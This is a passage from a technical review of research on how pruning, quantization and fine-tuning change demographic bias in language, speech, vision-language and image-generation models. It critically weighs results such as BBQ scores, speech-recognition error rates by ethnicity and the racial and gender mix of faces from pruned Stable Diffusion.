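They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons in three models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The table shows BBQ scores for religion in two of the models. Positive scores indicate stereotyped answers and negative scores anti-stereotyped ones.

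| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.5% | −1.7% |

Zeroing five neurons in the smaller model lowered bias on ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 raised it above the original level. In the larger model, zeroing 20 neurons almost eliminated bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on the other questions. The effects on generated text were just as unpredictable. Zeroing the same five neurons made the smaller model's continuation of a prompt about a Black man and a police officer less violent, but introduced hatred into its continuation of a prompt about a Latino family's new neighbours.

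Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in their score. A neuron that strengthens a stereotype and one that suppresses it can have the same score, so zeroing a mixture of the two can make the stereotype stronger or weaker. FairGRAPE also discards the sign when it squares the slope for each group.

Chance may also explain some of the fall from 5.3% to 3.7% on ambiguous questions. The percentages are consistent with a test of 600 questions, which would make the fall a net shift of ten answers. If the smaller model names a group in about 90% of these questions, as it does across BBQ, the sampling error of a single score is nearly four percentage points. Asking the same questions before and after pruning reduces the error in the change by an unknown amount. Martra and colleagues also report no control in which they zeroed other neurons.

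Pruning hardly changed the models' general ability. Across four versions of Llama-3.2-1B and five tests, the pruned models kept 99.5% of the dense model's performance on average, and perplexity rose from 11.99 to at most 12.12. However, the researchers did not run these tests on the version with the largest change in bias, the 3B model with 20 neurons zeroed for religion.

A score that keeps the direction of a neuron's effect seems to work better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, calculate how much each neuron adds to the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to two groups. In one test on gender, switching off the identified neurons narrowed the gap by 23% and doubling their activation widened it by 29%, while changing random neurons had little effect. Their model fills in missing words, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text.

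### Ordinary pruning compared with the dense model

Proskurina and colleagues tested nine models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Their main example of ordinary pruning is SparseGPT, which prunes a model one layer at a time without further training. In each layer, it removes the weights that least affect the layer's outputs on a sample of text, called calibration data, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

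The table shows the share of correct answers at 1:4 sparsity, where one weight in four is zero. The "group term" columns are for Proskurina and colleagues' method.

| Model | UnQover, dense | UnQover, SparseGPT | UnQover, group term | BBQ, dense | BBQ, SparseGPT | BBQ, group term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 17.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% | 41.6% | 37.0% | 37.9% |
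| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 33.3% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 55.9% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 71.7% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 39.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% | 82.8% | 64.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 66.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 90.3% | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 27.9% | 17.7% | 20.1% | 37.7% | 33.0% | 33.2% |

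After pruning with SparseGPT, five of nine models gave more unsupported answers than their dense versions on UnQover, and eight of nine did on BBQ. Phi-4-Mini improved by 3.5 points on UnQover but lost almost 19 points on BBQ. On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose in four models, fell in four and stayed the same in one, which is hard to explain if pruning generally weakens demographic associations.

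Other ordinary pruning methods did no better. Proskurina and colleagues found that magnitude pruning lowered the UnQover score in all three models for which they report it, and that Wanda lowered it in six of nine. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* also reports more stereotyped answers after pruning. Proskurina and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT and Wanda on 4,212 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, whereas most users would use general web text, so their results for these two methods may not be typical.

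In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) studied how pruning affects the fairness of opinion summaries. A fair summary represents each side in proportion to the source, so a summary of four positive and four negative reviews should not be mostly praise. They pruned TinyLlama, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them on political tweets and product reviews. They tested fairness only up to 40% sparsity because, at 50% sparsity, most pruning methods lowered summary quality. Fairness generally declined as sparsity rose, by an amount that depended on the method and the task.

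They also proposed a method of their own, High Gradient Low Activation (HGLA). It removes the weights with the lowest values of

score = |weight| × size of its typical input / size of its gradient

These weights contribute little to processing the input, but the output is sensitive to them. Huang and colleagues hoped that removing them would move the model away from its usual slant. On Llama 3 8B, with right-leaning tweets as calibration data and 40% sparsity, HGLA improved the balance between the two sides by 0.17 over the dense model, while Wanda worsened it by 0.13. An improvement of 1 would mean that an entirely one-sided summary became balanced. But with the same data and sparsity, HGLA worsened the balance by 0.26 on TinyLlama.

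People who compared pairs of summaries from TinyLlama rated HGLA the fairest of five pruning methods. It led SparseGPT by 30 points on a chess-style rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons. This is weak evidence because there were only 100 pairs in total, and the comparison did not include the dense model.

### A group term in the pruning objective

Debias-SparseGPT changes how SparseGPT chooses and adjusts weights. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as claims that women or men can't drive. If X₀ and X₁ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, and D is the change that pruning makes to the layer's weights, the method minimizes

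½ × ‖D X₀‖² + ½ × ‖D X₁‖² + ‖D (X₀ − X₁)‖²

The last term penalizes any change in how differently the layer responds to the two groups. The rest is ordinary SparseGPT on the same sentences.

Take two weights that both equal 1, and ignore the adjustments to other weights. The first receives an input of 1 for both sentences. The second receives 1.2 for one sentence and 0.4 for the other. Removing them costs

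first weight: ½ × (1 + 1) + 0 = 1.00

second weight: ½ × (1.44 + 0.16) + 0.64 = 1.44

SparseGPT would remove the second weight, whose score without the last term is only 0.80, while Debias-SparseGPT would remove the first. Debias-SparseGPT therefore protects weights that respond differently to the two groups, the kind that Fairness Pruning zeroes. The aim is to keep the dense model's behaviour, including its biases, much as Hashemizadeh and colleagues' constraint preserves existing gaps in accuracy.

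Debias-SparseGPT scored higher than SparseGPT on UnQover in all nine models. On BBQ it scored lower in four of them, by Proskurina and colleagues' own figures, although they say it scored higher there too. It scored higher than the dense model in five cases on UnQover and in only one on BBQ. Debias-SparseGPT reduced the models' general performance about as much as SparseGPT did. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with both methods, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63% to 60% with Debias-SparseGPT and to 59% with SparseGPT.

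Llama's 30-point gain on UnQover was unusually large. The other eight models gained an average of 2.5 points over SparseGPT. The objective cannot explain Llama's gain, because a method that perfectly preserved the dense model would have left the score at 30%. The gain also depended on the pattern of zeros. When Proskurina and colleagues removed the same share of Llama's weights without requiring one zero in every four, the score was only 35%.

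The dense Llama model appears to have been unsure of its answers. When it was right, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.55, compared with 0.96 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Small changes could then flip many answers at once, as they do for photographs near a classifier's decision boundary. If so, Llama's gain reflects its uncertainty on this test more than the value of the group term.

### How far the gains reach

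In both targeted and ordinary pruning, bias can change a lot while general ability barely changes. Magnitude pruning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's UnQover score by 22 points but its MMLU accuracy by only 3. A developer who checks only accuracy after compression could miss such a change. Targeted pruning can remove bias without much loss of ability because the two are only loosely linked.

The evidence is mixed on whether bias is specific to a context. Ma and colleagues' gains faded when they moved from finance to purchases, but the masks that Dasu and colleagues fitted to gender also reduced bias by race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. In one of Proskurina and colleagues' experiments at 2:4 sparsity, calibration pairs about religion led to better answers on questions about gender (58.5%) than pairs about gender did (55.5%).

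Gains may carry over between groups more easily than between situations, which would explain why these results differ. Dasu and colleagues changed the group but kept the same style of prompt and the same toxicity classifier. A mask that makes a model's continuations blander would lower the toxicity scores for all of these groups, but it might not change the price the model suggests for a car. Pruning aimed at one kind of bias can also worsen another. When Martra and colleagues zeroed five neurons chosen for age in Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a large amount of Spanish, its bias score for religion on ambiguous Spanish questions moved further from zero, from −9.7% to −14.8%.

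It is also unclear how much calibration data matters. Huang and colleagues found that it affected fairness less than the choice of pruning method did. But when Proskurina and colleagues added 256 ordinary conversations to their calibration data at 2:4 sparsity, Qwen-2.5-7B's UnQover score rose by 14 points with SparseGPT and 22 with the group term. With the larger data set, the two methods differed by only 5 points, and the better score, 47%, was still far below the dense model's 73%. Heavier pruning may explain the different findings, since sentences about stereotypes alone don't reliably show which weights a model needs for everything else.

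No one has yet shown that targeted pruning produces a gain that holds across prices, toxicity and stereotyped answers in the same model. The models tested are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues argue that companies that deploy a model should bear some of the legal responsibility for its biases, because they know the situation in which people will use it. But pruning a model for a single situation is not always the simplest remedy. In the price experiment, the seller's name doesn't affect what a bicycle is worth, so a company could close the gap completely by deleting the name from the prompt. Pruning would be more useful where the model needs the name or can infer a person's group from the rest of the text, but Ma and colleagues did not test those cases.

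## Whether the gains carry over to generative multimodal models

A generative multimodal model produces text or images and works with more than one medium, such as speech and text. Ordinary pruning of one such model, a speech recognizer, widened most gaps between groups. Pruned image generators often drew people of more varied races, but they also drew a higher share of women, which was already too high before pruning. For models that answer questions about images, the closest evidence is about quantization and fine-tuning rather than pruning. The most successful methods for classifiers choose which parameters to remove by their effect on a gap between groups, and none of these experiments did that.

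### The three parts of the model

Many models that generate text from speech or images have three parts. An encoder turns a recording or an image into lists of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for its tokens. The language model reads them along with a written instruction and generates its answer. If g is the encoder, W the projector and f the language model,

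answer = f(W(g(recording or image)), instruction)

*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (Huang, Thede and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, has 0.3 billion parameters in its encoder, 0.01 billion in its projector and 6.7 billion in its language model. Pruning the language model therefore saves by far the most memory.

The risks also depend on which part of the model is pruned. The language model has no access to what the encoder discards, so if a pruned encoder no longer separates two vowels in some accent, the language model has to infer the word from context. Pruning the language model can instead change the associations it uses to make such inferences. Vicuna-1.5, the language model in LLaVA, answered fewer BBQ questions correctly after Proskurina and colleagues pruned it.

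Pruning one part of a multimodal model can also make it work less well with the other parts. Huang and colleagues removed attention heads and neurons from LLaVA's language model, then asked the same benchmark questions with and without the images. At 15% sparsity, the average score fell by 9.1% with images and by 3.5% without them. They give the second figure as 1.07%, which does not match their published averages. At 45% sparsity, the score fell by 68% with images and by 57% without them, so the language model itself was badly damaged. After pruning to 15% sparsity, retraining only the projector restored over 95% of the original performance in all three models they tested.

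A gap that appears right after light pruning may therefore come from a poor fit between the parts, which a little retraining could repair. Huang and colleagues did not test this, because they did not break down any of their nine benchmark scores by group.

### A speech recognizer with fewer encoder layers

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar pruned the encoder instead, in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*. They connected the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, to Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They used Whisper encoders with 12, 24 and 32 layers, and removed the top layers two at a time. At each depth, they trained the projector between the encoder and the language model from scratch on 100 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. They did the same for the unpruned encoders, so that all the models had the same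 training. They kept the weights of the language model and the remaining encoder layers fixed.

They tested the models on 26,417 utterances from Fair-Speech, whose speakers report their own ethnicity, gender, age and socioeconomic status. The measure is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

The table gives word error rates for the largest encoder. These rates can exceed 100% if the model adds many words. The last two rows compare Black speakers with Asian speakers.

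| Layers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4% | 13.7% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 29.0% | 33.5% |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 23.0% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 34.2% | 37.3% |
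| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| All speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| Black–Asian gap, in points | 13.5 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Black–Asian ratio | 1.99 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 1.93 | 1.92 |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have concluded that pruning improved the model, even though errors rose for the group that already had the highest error rate.

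This result is uncertain. Kolluri and colleagues tested each change by resampling the test utterances 2,000 times, which gave a p-value of 0.009 for Black speakers. But they tested seven groups, and a simple correction for that raises the p-value to about 0.06. They also trained each projector only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The unpruned large encoder did worse than the unpruned medium one (21.6% against 20.4%), which may mean that its projector trained badly. If so, the improvement after removing two layers could be luck. Pruning the medium and small encoders immediately raised the overall error rate, by 2.3 and 10.8 points respectively.

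There is much stronger evidence that the gap widens with deeper pruning. Removing eight layers from the large encoder increased the gap between Black and Asian speakers by 11 points. The gap also grew with the other two encoders, from 14.5 points to 20.8 after removing six layers from the medium one, and from 18.4 to 20.2 after removing two from the small one. Pruning these two further pushed their overall error rates above 40%, the researchers' limit for a usable model. A model can meet that limit overall and still exceed it for one group. With six layers removed from the large encoder, the overall error rate was 32.0%, but the rate for Black speakers was 42.8%.

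The ratio between the two groups fell from 1.99 to 1.92 because the error rate for Asian speakers also nearly doubled. With white speakers as the comparison group, the gap grew from 6.6 to 19.3 points and the ratio rose from 1.32 to 1.61, so the fall in the first ratio does not mean that pruning made the recognizer fairer in relative terms.

Pruning did help one worse-served group. Removing two layers lowered the error rate by 2.5 points for Native American speakers and by 0.6 for Asian speakers, which narrowed the gap between them. But the same removal raised the rate for Native American speakers by 3.4 points with the medium encoder and by 10.4 with the small one, so the gain looks specific to one pair of training runs.

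The other attributes followed different patterns. Removing eight layers widened the gap between men and women from 3.3 points to 11.1, with men having the higher error rate. The gap between speakers of low socioeconomic status and affluent ones grew from 5.9 points to 7.2, although the ratio of their error rates fell from 1.36 to 1.24. The age gap narrowed by levelling down. The error rate for people aged 46 to 65, initially the highest, rose by 9.9 points, while the rate for those aged 31 to 45 rose by 19.8 points and became the highest.

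### Further training and other recordings

Kolluri and colleagues also tried to repair the pruned models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small sets of additional weights. They added these weights to the attention layers of the language model. The table compares the results with and without LoRA for the large encoder.

| | No layers removed, without → with LoRA | Eight layers removed, without → with LoRA |
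|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 21.6% → 17.7% | 37.6% → 33.0% |
| Asian | 13.7% → 11.1% | 26.5% → 22.2% |
| Native American | 21.5% → 14.4% | 33.5% → 26.2% |
| Black | 27.2% → 24.4% | 51.0% → 49.3% |
| Black–Asian gap, in points | 13.5 → 13.3 | 24.5 → 27.1 |
| Black–Asian ratio | 1.99 → 2.20 | 1.92 → 2.22 |

LoRA lowered the overall error rate at every depth but raised the ratio of error rates between Black and Asian speakers. The error rate for Native Hawaiian speakers rose from 13.4% to 13.8% with the unpruned encoder and from 13.7% to 14.4% with two layers removed. The largest gains went to groups with mid-range error rates, especially Native American speakers. These figures don't fully support Kolluri and colleagues' conclusion that LoRA helped every group and helped the already well-served groups most. After heavy pruning, Black speakers gained least, perhaps because the shortened encoder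 had lost distinctions in their speech that no change to the language model could restore.

The LoRA models also trained for four passes through the data instead of two, so some of the difference may come from longer training. With LoRA, removing two layers no longer improved the overall result but raised the error rate from 17.7% to 18.9%, so a developer would have noticed the damage.

On test recordings from Common Voice, the same source as the training data, the gaps persisted but changed less. Removing eight layers raised the error rate from 11.1% to 17.8% for English speakers with US accents, and from 15.8% to 24.8% for those with Indian and other South Asian accents. The gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, while the ratio barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.39. In Dutch, Belgian speakers had error rates 1.1 to 1.3 times those of speakers from the Netherlands at all usable pruning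 depths. The Danish model got more than a third of words wrong even before pruning, and too few of its test speakers had given their age, gender or accent for a useful comparison.

The English gap also widened in points on Common Voice, so the direction of the Fair-Speech results does not depend entirely on a mismatch between training and test recordings. But all these results come from one pruning method, which removes the top layers regardless of who is speaking. A mask chosen to protect the worse-served speakers might do better, but nobody has tested one on this model.

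### Lower bias in speech representations

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, pruned two speech encoders, Wav2Vec2 and MelHuBERT, which learn from recordings without transcripts. They measured whether an encoder represents some people's voices as more similar to pleasant-sounding speech than other people's. For each recording they calculated

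s = average similarity to speech with positive emotion − average similarity to speech with negative emotion

and compared two groups by

d = (average s for group 1 − average s for group 2) / standard deviation of s

A d of zero means neither group is closer to positive emotion, and values above 0.8 count as large. With women as group 1 and men as group 2, d was 1.21 for the unpruned Wav2Vec2 and 0.92 for MelHuBERT. Lin and colleagues also compared young with old speakers and speakers from the US with speakers from Korea, with 55 to 60 recordings per group.

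Row pruning was the most successful method. It removes whole units from a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each moment of the recording separately. In Wav2Vec2 it lowered d for gender, age and nationality. In MelHuBERT it lowered d for gender, while the scores for age and nationality turned negative, then moved back towards zero as pruning continued. Removing attention heads or single weights generally lowered d for age but had mixed effects on gender and nationality.

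Row pruning also made the encoders less accurate. The error rate of a speech-sound recognizer built on Wav2Vec2 rose from 5.7% to 17.3% at the highest sparsity, and for MelHuBERT it rose from 8.2% to 14.1%. Lost accuracy alone probably does not explain the lower bias, because removing attention heads from Wav2Vec2 raised the error rate even more, to 18.8%, without a consistent fall in d for gender or nationality. Retraining between rounds of pruning is also unlikely to explain it, since Lin and colleagues found that longer training tended to raise d.

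It is less clear how much a lower d benefits speakers. MelHuBERT had high scores even when untrained, with random weights, so the score must partly reflect how the network processes sound rather than a learned stereotype. The study also doesn't report error rates by group, and a recognizer could place women's and men's voices equally close to cheerful speech but still misunderstand one group far more often.

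The two speech studies therefore do not contradict each other. Lin and colleagues measured an association inside the encoder, while Kolluri and colleagues measured whether the transcript was right. An association matters only if some later use of the encoder depends on it. A system that infers emotion from a caller's voice might depend on it, but a transcription system is less likely to.

Masks that remove a demographic cue may also be harder to find for speech than for images. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) points out that accent, identity and emotion are mixed into the same signal as the words, while a face or symbol in a photograph may occupy one region. Removing information about accent could therefore also remove information needed to recognize the words.

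### Gaps in keyword spotting

A third speech study concerns classifiers small enough to run on a phone or earphone. Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, trained networks to recognize single spoken words in English, German, French and Kinyarwanda. They defined bias as

bias = |ln(performance for women / overall performance)| + |ln(performance for men / overall performance)|

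If performance is 0.80 for women, 0.90 for men and 0.85 overall, the bias is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. Pruning 169 networks with 72 combinations of settings each produced 12,168 pruned networks.

At 20% and 50% sparsity, neither accuracy nor bias changed much in most networks. Across the whole range, up to 90%, bias was significantly affected by both sparsity and the learning rate, which controls how much the remaining weights change at each step of retraining. In the statistical analysis, the learning rate accounted for nearly two thirds as much of the variation in bias as sparsity did. A developer who reports only a pruned network's sparsity therefore leaves out a setting that can substantially affect fairness.

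This experiment was a poor test of whether pruning can narrow a gap, because Hutiri and colleagues deliberately started from networks that were among the most accurate and least biased. These networks had little bias to remove, and almost any change to them is likely to add some.

### Image-and-text models after quantization

Studies of bias in compressed image-and-text models have mostly used quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision but removes no parameters. Their results can suggest what to look for after pruning but cannot establish its effects.

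Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2025) tested four versions of LLaVA in *LVLM-Compress-Bench*. They left out pruning because they wanted to study compression that works without fine-tuning, which pruning generally needs to restore performance. Instead, they reduced the precision of the weights and of the cache, which stores intermediate results so that the language model doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. Compressing the cache is even less like pruning than compressing the weights, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

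In one test, Kundu and colleagues used artificial images that differ in a person's gender or race but are otherwise as similar as possible. They measured how much more often the model linked men than women with certain occupations, and how differently it linked Black and white people with crime and status. Some of the cruder cache compression methods seemed to reduce these differences sharply, but Kundu and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong answers rather than less bias. The simplest 4-bit method, for example, reduced accuracy on a general test of questions about images from 78.5% to 0.09%.

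Another test counted stereotyped words in the model's descriptions of people. The simplest method scored well here too, because the model often produced no usable text. A more careful method kept accuracy on the general test at 76.2% with only 2 bits per number and left the gender and race scores close to the original model's. The apparent gains in fairness in this study came from models that no longer worked, just as GPT-Neo-125M looked least biased after random pruning had ruined its text.

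Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024), in *You Never Know*, compressed eight versions of CLIP with three methods of quantization. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text. It can classify and find images but writes no text, although LLaVA uses its image encoder. The researchers measured how much CLIP's ability to recognize different categories of people varied with gender presentation, skin tone and age. They also measured whether searches returned too many images of one group, using

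skew = ln(group's share of the results / group's share of all the images)

If men appear in half of the images but 60% of the results, the skew for men is ln(1.2), or 0.18.

The study found no consistent change in bias after quantization. Of the 66 published comparisons, 3 had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. However, each comparison averaged over at most eight models, so the study could have missed moderate effects. For one method, the largest recognition gap between genders could plausibly have fallen by as much as 2 points or risen by as much as 20. Bias rose in some individual models and fell in others, so a developer cannot rely on the average result for a particular model.

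Slyman et al. and Kundu et al. report results by group but leave pruning to future work. Huang et al. test pruning but don't break down their results by group.

### Group gaps in generated medical reports

Measuring a gap between groups is harder when the output is a paragraph rather than a label, because two radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words, and leaving out a finding can be as harmful as inventing one. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) scores each generated report against the radiologist's, averages the scores for each group, and takes the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

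They use several scores. RadGraph-F1 measures how closely the two reports agree on findings and their locations. GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors. Both run from 0 to 100 here, and higher is better.

The gaps can be large. The table compares LLaVA-Rad, an existing model that writes chest X-ray reports, with FairLLaVA, which is designed to narrow the gaps. The figures come from MIMIC-CXR. Each compares patients who are alike in the other two attributes, so age differences between racial groups, for example, do not affect the gap by race.

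| | RadGraph-F1 gap, LLaVA-Rad | RadGraph-F1 gap, FairLLaVA | GREEN gap, LLaVA-Rad | GREEN gap, FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Age | 10.4 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Gender | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The largest gaps were between age groups. Group size did not explain all the differences, since several models wrote worse reports for White patients, the largest racial group in the data.

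FairLLaVA's remedy is fine-tuning, and it removes no parameters. Much as in adversarial training, it trains the projector and a set of LoRA weights to write accurate reports while making it harder for a small classifier to predict a patient's age, race and gender from the language model's internal representation of the X-ray. Kolluri and colleagues' speech recognizer also used LoRA, but they trained it only to transcribe accurately, and the ratio between Black and Asian speakers grew. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the evidence from classifiers, where the retraining objective often mattered more than the pruning mask.

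FairLLaVA's gains were smaller on PadChest, a collection of X-rays with reports translated from Spanish. FairLLaVA scored 40.0 overall on GREEN, compared with 39.8 for LLaVA-Rad. The published results imply a GREEN gap between age groups of about 31 points with FairLLaVA and 32 with LLaVA-Rad.

Bhosale and colleagues recognize that a small gap can come from uniformly poor reports, and therefore combine the gap with overall quality:

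equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + gap)

This does not solve the problem. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores of 32.5 and 27.5. The overall score is 30, the gap is 5, and the equity-scaled score is 30/(1 + 5) = 5. If the better-served group's score drops to 28.5 and nobody gains, the overall score falls to 28 but the equity-scaled score rises to 28/(1 + 1) = 14. The measure also depends on the units. With scores written as fractions of 1, the same change lowers the result from 0.286 to 0.277, so levelling down now counts as a loss.

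On MIMIC-CXR, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had a higher equity-scaled GREEN score for race than FairLLaVA (5.6 against 3.1). Bhosale and colleagues attribute such results to poor overall performance combined with small gaps between groups.

### Pruned image generators

A prompt such as "A face of a CEO" usually has no correct answer, so researchers studying image generators look at who appears in the pictures instead. Paliwal, Jain and Sharma (2025) did this with two pruned versions of Stable Diffusion, which turns a written prompt into an image by removing noise step by step. Their method shares the name FairPrune with Wu and colleagues' method for skin disease, but the two are unrelated.

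The method gives each attention block, where the prompt influences the image, an adjustable mask value m between 0 and 1. If x is the block's input and B(x) its normal output, the masked output is

(1 − m) × x + m × B(x)

At m = 0 the input passes straight through, as if the block had been deleted. The mask values are trained for 500 steps, with all the original weights fixed, to minimize

(sum of m × (1 − m)) + (error in removing noise) + (1 − similarity to the original model's images) + (number of blocks kept − target number)²

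The first term pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, and the last sets how many blocks remain. The method then deletes every block with a value below 0.5.

The paper describes this as bias-aware pruning, but the loss has no term for bias. The only allowance for fairness is that the hand-selected training images are roughly balanced by gender and race. The third term of the loss may even work against fairness, because it rewards masks that reproduce the original model's images, including any bias in them.

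The test used 25 prompts in each of three categories and five images per prompt. A classifier assigned each face to one of two genders and one of four racial groups. The table gives each group's share of the images for the unpruned model and at 5% and 10% pruning. Equal representation would be 25% for each racial group and 50% for women.

| Model and prompts | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Women |
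|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-1.5, occupations | 80 → 38 → 64% | 8 → 20 → 17% | 7 → 34 → 16% | 6 → 9 → 3% | 70 → 82 → 85% |
| SD-1.5, adjectives | 54 → 36 → 68% | 18 → 30 → 21% | 14 → 23 → 10% | 14 → 10 → 2% | 77 → 82 → 93% |
| SD-1.5, activities | 67 → 34 → 66% | 9 → 22 → 22% | 17 → 38 → 6% | 7 → 5 → 6% | 67 → 84 → 85% |
| SD-2.0, occupations | 80 → 27 → 25% | 7 → 10 → 16% | 7 → 57 → 55% | 6 → 6 → 4% | 68 → 90 → 90% |
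| SD-2.0, adjectives | 70 → 38 → 46% | 14 → 22 → 20% | 7 → 32 → 22% | 10 → 8 → 11% | 75 → 84 → 79% |
| SD-2.0, activities | 58 → 24 → 27% | 17 → 16 → 16% | 13 → 54 → 49% | 12 → 6 → 8% | 79 → 84 → 89% |

At 5% pruning, the racial mix moved closer to equal shares in all six rows. The change was large for such light pruning, but unstable. In SD-1.5, 10% pruning brought the share of White faces back to about two thirds. In SD-2.0, pruning replaced a large majority of White faces with a smaller majority of Asian faces for some prompts. Faces classified as Indian, already rare, became rarer in most comparisons.

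The share of women moved further from 50% in every row at both levels of pruning. Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge that gender bias grew in some categories but conclude that pruning caused "minimal bias amplification". Their table does not support that conclusion for gender. In SD-2.0, women's share of the occupation images rose by 22 points.

The pruned models' images still matched their prompts. The score for this match fell only from 22.35 to 22.11 in SD-1.5 at 10% pruning. But the images changed considerably. The Fréchet inception distance, which would be near zero if the pruned and unpruned models produced similar collections of images, was 69 for SD-1.5 at 5% pruning and 124 at 10%. The racial mix may have changed because the pruned model generated different faces, rather than because the mask had removed a bias toward White ones. Retraining the masks on unbalanced images would have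 shown whether the balanced set made any difference.

Each share also depends on about 125 images from only 25 prompts, and on a classifier that can misjudge generated faces. An overall share can hide stereotypes, because a generator that drew every nurse as a woman and every CEO as a man could still produce equal numbers of women and men overall. To find out whether pruning weakens these stereotypes, researchers would have to compare the images prompt by prompt, with many more than five per prompt.
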